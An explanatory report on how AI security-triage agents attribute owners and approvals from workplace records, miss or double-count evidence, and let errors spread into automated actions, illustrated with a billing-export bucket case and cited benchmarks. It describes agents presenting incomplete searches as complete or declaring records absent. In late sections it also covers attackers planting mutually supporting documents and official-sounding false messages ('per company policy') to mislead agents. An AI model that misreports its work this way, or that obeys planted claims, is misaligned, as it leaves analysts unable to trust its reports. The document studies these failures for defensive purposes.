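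As documented, Neo assigns the ticket before it contacts the supposed owner. The person can object, but until then the ticket lists them as the assignee, and another agent may read their name there. ProjectDiscovery publishes no figures on how often the assignments are correct.

Gilat and colleagues built a system that stores facts and inferences separately. It treats a person's assignment to a ticket that names a resource as a fact, and the conclusion that the person works on that resource as an inference. A reviewer can therefore accept the fact and question the inference.

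### The one measurement from security work

Gilat and colleagues appear to have published the only test of how well agents attribute security findings to their owners. They found no peer-reviewed work on attributing deployed cloud resources to people, and no published evaluation method for any of the commercial products they reviewed. They work for Sola Security and tested their own system.

They took 100 resources, such as databases and network gateways, from one organisation's Amazon cloud. The evidence came from real workplace records, including 16,590 Jira tickets, 10,005 pull requests, cloud logs and a staff directory of 73 people, but not from chat, wikis or email. Their system had learned the organisation's habits in advance, such as which tags were reliable. They compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, which had read-only access to the live systems and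 no guidance about the organisation.

The researchers had no list of the true owners, so they pooled everyone that either agent proposed and had a language model check the evidence for each person against the original records. They then weighted each confirmed person by the strength of their connection to the resource. In the basic scheme, someone who was named on the resource, or who built, changed or ran it, counted as 1. Work on its surroundings counted as 0.5, dependence on it as 0.25, and a mention as 0.1. *Weighted recall* is the share of the pool's total weight that an agent found. *Weighted precision* is the weight an agent found divided by the number of its candidates that the check confirmed or rejected.

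| | Sola's system | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted recall | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| Weighted precision | 86.6% | 77.4% |
| People named on the resource or recorded as its creator (49 in the pool) | 47 | 48 |
| People working directly on resources with no such owner (123 in the pool) | 117 | 47 |

Sola's system and Claude Code both did well when a name was written on the resource or its creator was on record. They differed when nobody had recorded an owner and the agent had to follow tickets and code changes to find one. Pull requests and commits supported 46% of the confirmed owners that Sola's system found, compared with 2% for Claude Code. Both agents rarely made outright errors. The check rejected 12 candidates from Sola's system and 10 from Claude Code. Eight of each agent's rejected candidates had left the organisation or did not appear in its directories.

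These results are encouraging, but they don't mean that 92% of findings would reach the right person. Recall counts only owners that at least one of the two agents found, so true recall may be lower. The judge was a language model, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators. They also did not ask the people named whether they considered themselves owners.

The larger limitation is the broad definition of an owner. Sola's system returned about two confirmed people per resource, while a ticket normally has one assignee. The scoring also treats building, changing, operating and being accountable for a resource as equal. Tomasz, Ines and Farid could all earn full marks for the invoice service, and the score would be the same whichever of them the agent asked to accept the risk.

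### Routing incidents to the right team

Cloud companies have worked for longer on the related problem of sending a service failure to the team that can fix it. Most of these incidents are outages and faults, so the results apply only partly to security.

Microsoft has used DeepTriage in its Azure cloud since 2017 to suggest five teams that might handle each new incident. The system predates the use of language models for this work and combines 16 smaller models trained on past incidents from more than 4,000 teams. Pham, Jain and colleagues (2020) report in *DeepTriage* that the five suggestions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.9%. The score fell to 74.1% for incidents that people had already transferred at least twice. The first suggestion alone performed only modestly, which matters because an agent that routes incidents by itself has to pick one team. When teams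 added their own fixed rules and used DeepTriage only where no rule applied, accuracy rose above 90%.

A later Microsoft system, Triangle, gives each team an agent based on a language model. One agent proposes candidate teams, whose agents search their own monitoring data and then vote. A team with more than half the votes gets the incident. Otherwise, the process starts again with new candidates. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Triangle* that production accuracy was "up to 97%", the figure for the best of six teams. The others ranged from 64% to 96%, and the team at 64% received incident descriptions that monitoring tools had filled in from templates, with little context.

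The offline test is more informative about the first choice. Yu and colleagues used 15 months of resolved incidents and kept the last three months for testing. Triangle chose the right team at the first attempt in 54.7% of cases and within five attempts in 91.7%. An older deep-learning method reached 43.4% and 67.6%. When the researchers stopped the agents from fetching monitoring data, Triangle's accuracy within five attempts fell to 65.8%, which means that much of its success came from looking for more evidence when the first description was insufficient.

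Microsoft also uses a simpler version, in which a team's agent only accepts or rejects an incoming incident. In *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle system*, Microsoft reports that this version was 90% accurate and that six teams were using it by January 2025. An engineer reviews the incidents the agent accepts. In *Intelligent Triage*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) turned past routing decisions into reusable rules and ran the resulting system in Azure for more than six months. Their abstract reports accuracy about 10 percentage points higher, without identifying the baseline.

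These studies share a weakness in how they define the right team. DeepTriage learned from the first team to mitigate each incident, and Yu and colleagues scored Triangle's production results against the team that finally resolved it. Pham and colleagues found that some Azure teams, as a matter of policy, fix incidents for which another team is responsible. Microsoft then added a separate field for the responsible team. Without such a field, a routing system learns which team usually does the work, but "owner" can also mean the team responsible.

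### People also send tickets to the wrong team

People also misroute tickets, so it would be unfair to compare agents with perfect human routing. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a systematic review, notes that experts commonly misdirect tickets through error or inexperience. Pham and colleagues found that nearly a third of the incidents reported by Azure's customers changed teams at least once. They also cite a study of a large commercial cloud in which between 4.11% and 91.58% of incidents were rerouted, a wide range that presumably reflects differences between services. Rerouting made incidents take more than ten times as long to mitigate.

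Existing practice looks better in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which found that 90.7% of incidents detected by monitoring software reached the correct team the first time. Of the incidents that people detected, 14.3% needed reassignment. Monitoring software puts the name of the failing service in the ticket's title, which makes the correct team easy to identify. The 90.7% is therefore a poor benchmark for Triangle's 54.7%, since the two sets of incidents may differ greatly in difficulty.

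Even experienced staff don't always know which team is responsible. One senior engineer told the DeepTriage team that "teams get re-org so often that scope changes from time to time". Agents can at least make the first assignment quickly. After Triangle's introduction, the average time before the correct team engaged fell by 18% to 91%, depending on the team.

An agent that sometimes misroutes tickets could still improve ordinary routing, because the team that receives a misdirected ticket will usually notice and send it on. Closing the alert, as the agent recommends in the billing-export case, removes this safeguard. Data Platform, the actual owner, would never receive a ticket to dispute.

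### Who is "Speaker 3"?

An agent that quotes a meeting has to get both the words and the speaker right. Transcription software usually works out who spoke in two stages. *Diarisation* divides the recording by voice and gives each voice an anonymous label, such as "Speaker 3". *Speaker identification* then matches each label to a known person, often using a stored voice sample. If everyone joins a video call from their own account, the software can sometimes use the account names instead, but that doesn't help when several people share a microphone.

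Errors in the first stage can split one person into two speakers or merge two people into one. Merging is especially dangerous because identifying the speaker later puts both people's words under the same name. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) points out that a misattributed word can attach a commitment to the wrong person, unlike a missing word, which leaves a gap in the record.

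Researchers tested whether transcription systems could keep the same identity for each person across 129 real office meetings, the same meetings replayed with added noise, and recordings of dinner parties. Their error rate counts missing, extra and wrong words, including correct words under the wrong name, as a share of the words spoken. Averaged over the three conditions, the best system, the researchers' own, had an error rate of 47.13%, and the next best had 54.75%. The recordings were difficult, with one distant microphone and people talking over each other for about 30% of the speech in the office meetings. The figures also combine misheard words with wrong speakers, so they don't mean that half the statements had the wrong name.

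*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how accurately two sets of models named the person responsible for each action item. The researchers, who work for Otter.ai, a maker of meeting-transcription software, generated 570 hours of artificial meetings at 160 simulated organisations, with matching emails and slides. Because they had created the organisations, they knew who had taken on each task.

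| Material available to the models | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of one meeting | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus their own output from earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| The same, plus slides, emails and voice samples | 69.0% | 63.0% |

Without voice samples, a model may only be able to name "Speaker 3", which could explain Gemini's very low starting point. Neither system gained much from its own earlier notes. Even with everything available, the models got roughly a third of the assignments wrong. The meetings were synthetic, and real ones could be harder or easier, but an agent that reads only one transcript is in the same position as the models in the first row, or a worse one.

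A summary can name the wrong speaker even when the transcript is correct. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, has a category for summaries that swap or misname the speakers. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions, notes that language models can also compensate for some errors in the transcript, including wrong speakers. For example, if someone replies "thanks, Marek", a model can infer that Marek spoke before. The inference may well be right, but a summary that prints only "Marek" doesn't show that the name was inferred.

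### Quotes, namesakes and bots

Written records put a name beside each message, so attribution looks easier than it is. The person who forwards an email did not write the forwarded text, but if a search tool returns the body as one block, an agent may credit them with a sentence such as "approved, go ahead", which someone else wrote months earlier about another system. The sender of the billing-export email may have no opinion on who owns the bucket.

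Names can also point to the wrong person, because a company may have two people called Priya and chat tools often show a display name that the user can change. Gilat and colleagues matched people by their official email address, which is safer than matching by name. A shared account can't identify which of its users is which.

A deployment bot may appear in the logs as the creator of a bucket, and a workflow bot may post "exception approved" in a channel. Gilat and colleagues never accept an automated account as an owner. Their system traces the bot's action back to the code change or ticket that started it and treats the people named there as candidate owners. The same approach would suit approvals, because the bot's post shows only that a workflow reached a certain state. The workflow's log may show who gave the approval.

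### Reporting, proposing, agreeing and approving

Even when an agent identifies the right speaker, it can mistake what that person was doing. "The bucket is open" reports a fact, "Could we leave it open until Friday?" proposes something, and "Fine by me" from a colleague expresses agreement. If Ruth says "Fine by me" in reply to a request that names the bucket, the reason and the end date, it could be an approval.

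Agreement and approval are often worded the same way. The difference depends on whether the speaker is entitled to accept the risk and knew what they were accepting. A thumbs-up under a long message is even weaker evidence of approval, since it may only mean "I've read this". An agent therefore needs to know who the speaker is, what they have authority to approve and what request they were answering, and this information may be stored in three different systems. None of the studies above measures how often an agent mistakes a report or a proposal for an approval.

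Priya's message, "the export bucket stays open for the auditors until Friday", is a report, not an approval. It suggests that somebody decided to keep the bucket open, but it doesn't identify who. She may have been passing on Ruth's approval, describing her own plan or repeating what she had heard from the auditors. Since she sent the message, she is the obvious person to ask.

"Speaker 3" said "I'll take" about "the export bucket", which could mean fixing it, looking into it or becoming its permanent owner. If the meeting invitation lists Priya, an agent may fill in her name and so claim that she both reported the exposure and took charge of it, when the only evidence is her presence. A voice match or a question to the people who attended could identify the speaker, but the offer still wouldn't be permission to leave the bucket open.

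From these five records, the agent could have written: "Priya reports that an export bucket is open for auditors until Friday. An old wiki page lists Payments as the owner of billing-export-02, but nobody has confirmed this. An unidentified speaker offered to take an export bucket. No record shows that anyone approved public access to billing-export-02."

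## Outdated, missing and repeated records

An agent can quote a record accurately, attribute it to the right person and still reach the wrong conclusion. The record may be outdated, the agent may have missed another record that would have changed the decision, or several records that seem to agree may all repeat one source. All three happened in the billing-export case. The wiki page predates the reorganisation, the agent found no record of the reorganisation, and the email mentions Payments again without adding information.

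### Records that no longer hold

In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that an outdated wiki page had contributed to a failure of its online shop. The failure was operational and did not involve a security decision, but a triage agent that reads an old wiki page could mislead an analyst in the same way.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarised the press reports for Fortune. According to the Financial Times, four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout, prices and account details. The newspaper had seen two versions of a document Amazon prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter, but that reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC reported that the senior vice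 president in charge had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon disputed much of this in a public correction. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and its cloud business, AWS, was not involved in any of them. In the incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed its own systems for letting a user's error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

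Neither Amazon nor Roytburg identifies which incident followed from the advice, so the six-hour failure cannot be attributed to the wiki page. The word "inferred" could also mean either that the page contained the bad advice or that the tool drew a wrong conclusion from old facts. In either case, the advice affected the shop's systems only because a person followed it.

Even a capable model may fail to discount a record with an old date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested this outside the workplace, using official recommendations that newer ones had replaced. The researchers gave current and outdated documents the same format, and presented the same old document at two dates, one while its recommendation was valid and one after it had been replaced. A model that takes dates into account should give the old answer only at the first date. But an outdated document could overturn an answer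 that the same model got right without any documents. Models almost always followed matching up-to-date documents, so they could use what they retrieved but were poor at judging when to trust it. For private facts, such as who owns billing-export-02, a model is unlikely even to have a correct answer from training.

Old and new versions of a document also tend to use nearly the same words, which makes them hard for a search tool to separate. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from the documentation of Node.js, a programming platform. Someone asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0, and an ordinary search returns passages from versions 14, 15 and 16. Version 16.20.2 lists the function as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using it, while the earlier versions list it as experimental or stable. The results include the correct passage, but the model may still answer from one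 of the others.

Even a clearly dated record can mislead. A wiki page's "last edited" date changes when somebody fixes a typo, even if nobody rechecked the owner. In Priya's message, the meaning of "until Friday" depends on when she sent it. If she sent it two weeks ago, the auditors should have finished, and her message is now a reason to ask why the bucket is still open.

*Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business records, includes questions in which more than one record could be the right one. In one question, the records gave conflicting amounts, and a field in the customer database identified the system of record. Claude Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model, found that field in every run. In two other questions, nothing identified the right record, so the agent had to work it out from dates. One required noticing that a project had stopped changing on a certain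 day, and the other that only one proposal's guaranteed price covered the date of signing. Twelve agents gave only one correct answer in 72 runs of these two questions.

The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on those two questions than on any others, and they never declined to answer. The researchers suggest that an agent reads the record named in the question, finds a plausible value and stops. Letting agents write code helped greatly with calculations but did not help with these questions. Two questions are a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that labelling the system of record in a field the agent will read may help more than switching to a stronger model.

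### Records the agent did not find

A search tool usually returns only the best matches, often ten or twenty, so it can leave out a relevant record that ranks lower. It can also miss a record that uses different wording from the query. In *Follow the Entities*, Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a search for a project's public name, which would miss meeting notes that record a launch decision under the project's internal codename.

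Larger archives make the problem worse. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of search on collections of 5,000 to about 512,000 records. As the collection grew, the top ten results contained a smaller share of the needed records, for both keyword search and search by similarity of meaning.

Access permissions also hide records. An agent with an ordinary employee's rights can't read a private finance channel, and some tools return an empty list instead of an error when the agent lacks permission. Wider rights create a different risk. Jeong and colleagues warn that their system, which collects what many documents contain about one person or project, could expose documents to users who aren't allowed to see them. They suggest building a separate version for each permission level. That would protect the documents, but agents with different rights could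 then reach different conclusions about the same alert.

*WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) points out that relevant context exists in people's heads and in unrecorded conversations as well as in records. If a finance director approved the open bucket in a corridor conversation, no search will find the approval, although a later message may mention it.

### How well agents search workplace records

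Companies rarely release their chat and email, so researchers mostly test agents on the records of invented companies. Salesforce's HERB benchmark is an early example that combines chat, meetings, documents and code. To build it, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, 2025) used language models to simulate a software company with 530 employees and 30 products. The simulation produced 39,190 records, most of them Slack messages. Experts wrote the test questions, such as which features a team had discussed but never built.

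The records contain the answers to 815 of the questions. The researchers scored the agents' answers to these questions out of 100, using a language model's rating for free-text answers and an F1 score for answers that had to name particular people, customers or files. The best agent, based on GPT-4o, averaged 33.0. The researchers also made the task easier in stages to find out what lowered the scores.

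| Material available to the model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Search across the whole company | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Search within the right product's records | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| All of that product's records, with no search | 38.8 | 76.6 |
| Only the records needed for the answer | 61.7 | 85.8 |

Most of Gemini's lost points were due to the search, since its score rose from 41.9 to 76.6 when it received the product's records directly. GPT-4o scored slightly lower with all those records than with search, so it also had trouble using a large amount of material. The researchers examined 50 of the GPT-4o agent's runs and found that it tended to rely on the first result and seldom searched further.

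Models still made some errors when they had exactly the right records. In one common error, both Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 assumed that people discussing an earlier release of a product had also worked on it.

HERB also includes 699 questions that the records can't answer. These are especially relevant to triage, because an agent looking for an approval must be able to report that it found none. The share that agents recognised as unanswerable ranged from 6% for o4-mini to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The GPT-4o agent, which did best on the answerable questions, recognised only 23%. Without any records, GPT-4o recognised 89%, so related but insufficient records seem to have made it more likely to answer.

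Newer models have since done better on part of HERB. Jeong and colleagues used its 238 free-text questions and found that GPT-5.5 scored 66.9 when it received only the right documents and 62.3 when it had to search the files. The drop was much larger for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, which went from 72.9 to 44.9. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because Jeong and colleagues used a smaller collection and a different judge, and left out the unanswerable questions.

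GPT-5.5 had more trouble with 80 questions from EnterpriseRAG-Bench that each required several documents. It found an average of 62% of the documents it needed, in a collection of only 2,819. The share rose to 76% when Jeong and colleagues gave the model a prebuilt page for each recurring person, project or incident, with links to every document that mentioned it. Such pages could help a triage agent use a bucket's name to find a reorganisation notice that never mentions the alert.

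The full EnterpriseRAG-Bench contains about 500,000 synthetic records from nine workplace tools, including Slack, Gmail, Jira and Confluence. Its main developer, Onyx, sells workplace search software. GPT-5.4 answered 69% of the 500 questions correctly with keyword search and 61% when an agent explored the files itself. It recognised all 20 questions whose answers were missing, whichever search method it used.

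That result is much better than HERB's, which may be partly because the model was newer. The questions may also have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. There were only 20 of them, and a system that got 10% of such questions wrong would still have about a one in eight chance of getting all 20 right.

An agent can miss information even when it searches a small archive. Sutradhar and colleagues generated four sets of project email, each with fewer than 200 messages, and tested two agents based on GPT-5.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model scored their answers 0.75 to 0.88 for factual accuracy but only 0.41 to 0.67 for completeness, meaning how much of the required information they included. In triage, the missing information could be that an exception has ended or that a bucket now belongs to another team.

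*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 852 tasks built from real workplace sessions. The best system scored 0.663 out of 1 on a checked subset of 120 tasks. The score measures the quality of finished work, such as the files an agent delivers, not how often the agent missed a decisive record. The sessions contain internal company material, and the researchers haven't released them.

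### What an empty search means

An agent that fails to find a record may report that the record doesn't exist. In one example from Jeong and colleagues, an agent had to find out how a specification represented signing. The answer was in two documents, which a topic-based index had placed in the same group. The agent explored several other groups, failed to find the documents and concluded that they didn't exist.

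The size of this mistake depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose 200 alerts concern public buckets, and someone has recorded an approval for 100 of them. If the agent finds 62% of existing approvals, roughly the rate at which GPT-5.5 found documents in the test above, it will find 62 and miss 38. Its search will come back empty for 138 alerts, and 38 of those (28%) will have a recorded approval. An empty result makes an approval less likely, but doesn't justify the claim that nobody approved the exposure. An empty search for signs of an attack could likewise lead the agent to dismiss a real one.

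Models don't reliably become more cautious when evidence is missing. In experiments reported in *EchoSpec* (2026), researchers deleted the original source of the answer to a question. Every model they tested declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often than when the source was available. Training a model to search can make this worse. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a common method called Search-R1, the rate at which it declined questions with deleted sources fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. The questions were general and didn't cover workplace records.

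*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, sets a useful standard for such cases. If a necessary tool keeps failing, the agent should report the failure or mark which parts of its answer it couldn't verify. It fails the test if it works around the problem and presents the result as complete. If sources conflict, it should tell the user instead of silently choosing one. A triage agent could meet this standard by listing the systems it searched, the period it covered and any channels it couldn't open.

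### The Oslo experiment

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much an agent's verdict improves when the agent can look for more evidence. They used security logs, not workplace records, and took two 30-minute periods from one web server. During one, an attacker scanned the server, tried many passwords and attempted to get in. The other contained no known attack. For both periods, the researchers invented an alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour".

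In the baseline condition, a model received the alert and a short summary of the network log, with event counts, the most frequent warnings and the busiest addresses. It then chose a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. In the other condition, it could first select up to four prepared database queries, write one of its own and search the text logs for keywords. The same model summarised the results in a second call, and in a third it gave its verdict or requested one more round of evidence.

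The researchers ran four models (GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B) 100 times in each condition. The table shows the verdict totals across all four models.

| Period and evidence | Malicious | Benign | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, summary only | 0 | 136 | 264 |
| Attack, with further searches | 370 | 7 | 23 |
| No attack, summary only | 0 | 177 | 223 |
| No attack, with further searches | 2 | 226 | 172 |

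None of the models detected the attack from the opening summary alone. With further searches, they detected it in an average of 93% of runs. One model based its verdict on 286 failed logins for a single user, a detail missing from the summary.

The baseline failures were less serious than they may sound. Eilertsen and colleagues write that all models classified the attack as benign, but their figures show that about two thirds of those verdicts were "uncertain". Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* concludes that a model without a structured process "will guess". That fits Gemma, which answered "benign" every time, but not GPT-5-mini, which answered "uncertain" every time. If a person reviews uncertain cases, GPT-5-mini would have sent the attack to that person, while Gemma would have closed the case.

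Further searches helped less when the activity was harmless. The models left 43% of those runs uncertain, including all 100 of GPT-5-mini's. Eilertsen and colleagues reasonably prefer an uncertain verdict to a missed attack, but a team using GPT-5-mini this way would still have had to review every false alarm.

The 93% also comes from repeated runs on one attack, so it measures how consistently the models solved that case, not how many different attacks they would catch. The models were small, and the second condition added both evidence and reasoning steps, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The agents also couldn't search outside the 30-minute period, so they couldn't have seen the start of an attack that began the day before, or a message announcing a security test.

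### Several records, one source

The agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each record should change its confidence in a claim. It multiplies its prior odds that the claim is true by the record's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the record would be if the claim were true as if it were false.

Suppose that, before reading anything, the agent puts the odds that Payments owns billing-export-02 at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that a wiki page naming Payments is four times as likely to exist if Payments owns it as if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others.

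| Records counted | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Wiki page | 1/4 × 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Wiki page, with the email as independent evidence | 1/4 × 4 × 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The email quotes the wiki page, so its sender would have written the same words whether or not the page was right. The email's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the correct probability stays at 50%. If the sender had checked with Payments before quoting the page, the email would be some independent evidence. A ratio of 1.5, for example, would raise the probability to 60%.

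Double counting also makes the mistake harder to correct. If the agent later finds a reorganisation notice that divides the odds by four, the probability should fall from 50% to 20%. An agent that counted the email as independent would only lower its estimate from 80% to 50%, and might still name Payments.

A citation check won't catch this, because both records do name Payments. The agent has to trace each record back to its origin and count that origin once. Quotation marks, links and identical wording can help, but people often repeat a fact without saying where they read it. An agent's own earlier summary can become another copy if somebody pastes it into a ticket. The Amazon case has the same problem. Roytburg's account of the outdated wiki comes from Amazon's statement, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence for it.

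Language models don't necessarily do this calculation, and repetition may mislead them in another way. *EchoSpec* describes tests in which researchers added copies of a misleading claim, called echoes, to the material that three agents could search. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs with one echo, but in only 20% to 31% with eight, because the echoes filled the top results and the agents stopped searching early.

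With eight copies, agents that missed the primary evidence followed the echoes in 70% to 85% of runs. Agents that found it followed the echoes in 25% to 34% of runs, no more often than with a single copy. Repetition therefore seems to have worked mainly by keeping agents from finding better evidence. The questions may have been easier in the runs where agents found the evidence, so the comparison doesn't fully settle the cause. The setup also favoured the echoes, since an agent could make only four queries with three results each, and eight copies could fill two thirds of the 12 results. Still, an agent that finds the wiki page and several emails quoting it should keep looking for the staff directory or the reorganisation notice.

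An attacker may also write records to mislead the agent. *Adversarial Hallucination Engineering* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an attacker who plants a small group of documents that support one another, including one that imitates a reputable source. Its reported success rates come from a formula that already assumes planted documents work better together, so they aren't evidence of how real models behave. Ordinary errors, such as old pages and careless copies, arise for reasons unrelated to the alert, and a newer record will often contradict them. An attacker can choose the claim, the wording and the number of copies to suit the agent's searches, and can target the one alert that would expose the attack. Agreement between records may therefore be part of the deception, and a team can't use an error rate from ordinary records to predict how its agent will handle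 planted ones.

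## How a wrong fact becomes an automated action

In the billing-export case, the agent's mistake about SEC-412 does harm only once software acts on it. Each step between the report and that action shortens the text, often removing the words that would have made a reader suspicious.

### From a note to a closed alert

Suppose the company's agent takes notes while it searches, writes a summary from them, and fills in fields in the ticketing system. A fixed rule then closes any alert that has a named owner and an approved exception.

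| Step | Result | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Working note | "SEC-412 accepts the risk for a billing-export bucket, probably this one" | The name in the ticket, billing-export-01 |
| Summary | "Public access approved under SEC-412" | The word "probably", and the difference between accepting a risk and approving public access |
| Ticket fields | Owner: Payments. Exception: SEC-412, approved | Any sign that a model inferred these values |
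| Closing rule | Alert closed as expected behaviour | SEC-412 itself, because the rule reads only the word "approved" |

The working note is a reasonable guess, and the agent could still check it. The ticket field has no value for "probably", so it can't record the doubt even if the summary does. The rule then works as intended. Fixed checks like those in Cerebro might not stop the error either. A check on the owner passes because Payments still exists as a team, and a check on the ticket number passes because SEC-412 is a real exception.

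The ticket has no field for an end date, so it also omits Priya's "until Friday." Even if somebody had approved the exposure until Friday, the alert would stay closed the week after.

More agents mean more places to lose information. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security products at Cerebras Systems, told SC Media (2026) that identity, authority and context can disappear as a request moves between agents, which makes it hard to work out who acted and on whose authority. This is a practitioner's observation, not backed by counts of how often it happens.

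### Who notices the mistake

A wrong fact can lead to several kinds of action, and who has a reason to complain depends on the action. The times below are inferred from how each action works, not measured.

| Outcome | Who is likely to notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful dismissal | An auditor, an outsider who finds the files, or nobody | Weeks, months or never |
| Misrouting | The team that receives the ticket | When somebody reads it, usually within hours or days |
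| Withdrawal of access or isolation of a machine | The person locked out, or the machine's users | Minutes or hours, longer for a rarely used account |
| Change to code or configuration | Users or automatic tests, if something breaks | Minutes if it breaks something; possibly months if it only weakens a protection |

Wrongly dismissing an alert is the hardest mistake to notice because it doesn't disrupt anything people use. If billing-export-02 holds real customer data and a stranger downloads it, the bucket keeps working. The alert has left the queue, and the quickly closed case slightly improves the team's figures. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on multi-agent alert triage, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. That figure covers breaches in general, so it is only a rough guide to how long a dismissed attack might continue.

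A vulnerability finding may be reviewed again, because a nightly scanner will report the public bucket again unless the stored exception suppresses the repeat. A suspicious login happens once, so later scans won't report it.

Isolating a healthy machine can cause more immediate damage than closing an alert, but its users will soon report that they can't work. Changes to a live system are harder to classify. Bansal says agents can correctly identify an anomaly but recommend the wrong remedy because they lack business context.

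### Six claims that are each probably right

To close the alert on billing-export-02, the agent needs all of these claims to be right:

1. The alert concerns billing-export-02.
2. SEC-412 covers that bucket.
3. The risk that somebody accepted is public access.
4. That person was entitled to accept it.
5. The acceptance still holds.
6. Nobody has used the exposure to take data.

Suppose each claim is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent. The probability that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. In the other 26% of cases, the agent closes the alert based on at least one wrong claim, although some of those alerts will be harmless anyway. For a 95% chance that all six are right, each claim would need to be right about 99.1% of the time.

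Errors in triage are often not independent. An agent that confuses billing-export-01 with billing-export-02 can get several claims wrong at once. In the next table, every claim is 95% likely to be right, and only the way errors occur together changes. The last column is for a reviewer who picks one claim at random and checks it perfectly against its source.

| How errors occur | All six claims right | Chance that the check exposes a faulty report |
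|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per report | 70% | 17% |
| Independently | 74% | 19% |
| A mix-up spoils all six claims in 4% of cases; other errors are independent | 90% | 51% |
| All six claims wrong together | 95% | 100% |

Shared causes therefore make faultless reports more common, if the accuracy of each claim stays the same, but they also make faulty reports more convincing. After a mix-up, the claims may agree because they all describe billing-export-01, so a reviewer who checks only for agreement will find nothing wrong. The reviewer is more likely to catch the mix-up by opening a source and comparing it with the original alert.

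A single error in a chain of dependent lookups is a common cause of several wrong findings. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built for a university's security team. It starts with a suspicious outside address, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, looks up which device held that internal address, and then finds the person registered to the device. Networks often reassign internal addresses, so if the agent uses the wrong time for the device lookup, it could find a laptop that held the address at that time but had nothing to do with the alert. It could then correctly identify the laptop's owner, and every later step would concern the wrong person.

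### Errors that spread between agents

In 2023, researchers used the term "snowballing" for a similar problem within a single model. A model that begins with a wrong answer may add further false claims to justify it. Recent experiments track errors through groups of agents, and their results differ.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in one agent's instructions and counted how many other agents repeated or relied on it. They tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents, and in five of them the notice reached every agent. Some of these groups included an agent assigned to review the work.

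The researchers fitted a model of the spread in which each colleague that has adopted the claim gives an agent a separate chance, β, of adopting it too. With *k* such colleagues, the probability of adoption in one round is:

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For a network without a central agent, the best-fitting β was 0.37. At that value, one colleague would pass on the claim 37% of the time, two would 60% of the time, and three 75%. In every network, the fitted rate at which agents dropped the claim was at most 2.5% per round. The formula describes agents that find a claim more persuasive each time it is repeated, even when all the repetitions come from one notice.

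In frameworks where a central agent directs the others, errors spread much further when they began with that agent. They reached the whole group in both LangGraph and CrewAI, while errors that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of the group in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An agent that coordinates several searches, as in Anthropic's CLUE, has a similar central position, though nobody has run this test on CLUE.

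These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads. A model normally treats its instructions as reliable, so the planted notice had an advantage over an old wiki page. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as a message, it corrupted the final result in 0% to 46.7% of runs, depending on the framework and task. Adding official-sounding language, such as "per company policy", raised this to at least 85% in five of the six frameworks. That second test simulated an attack, but an honest mistake can also sound official if someone records it as "Public access approved under SEC-412" rather than "probably this one".

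The paper also reports that early errors become harder to correct, which it calls *consensus inertia*, but its evidence for this is weaker. When the researchers intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, the group had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing the error. Those figures measure how much material somebody would have to clean up, and they would rise with time even if every correction succeeded immediately.

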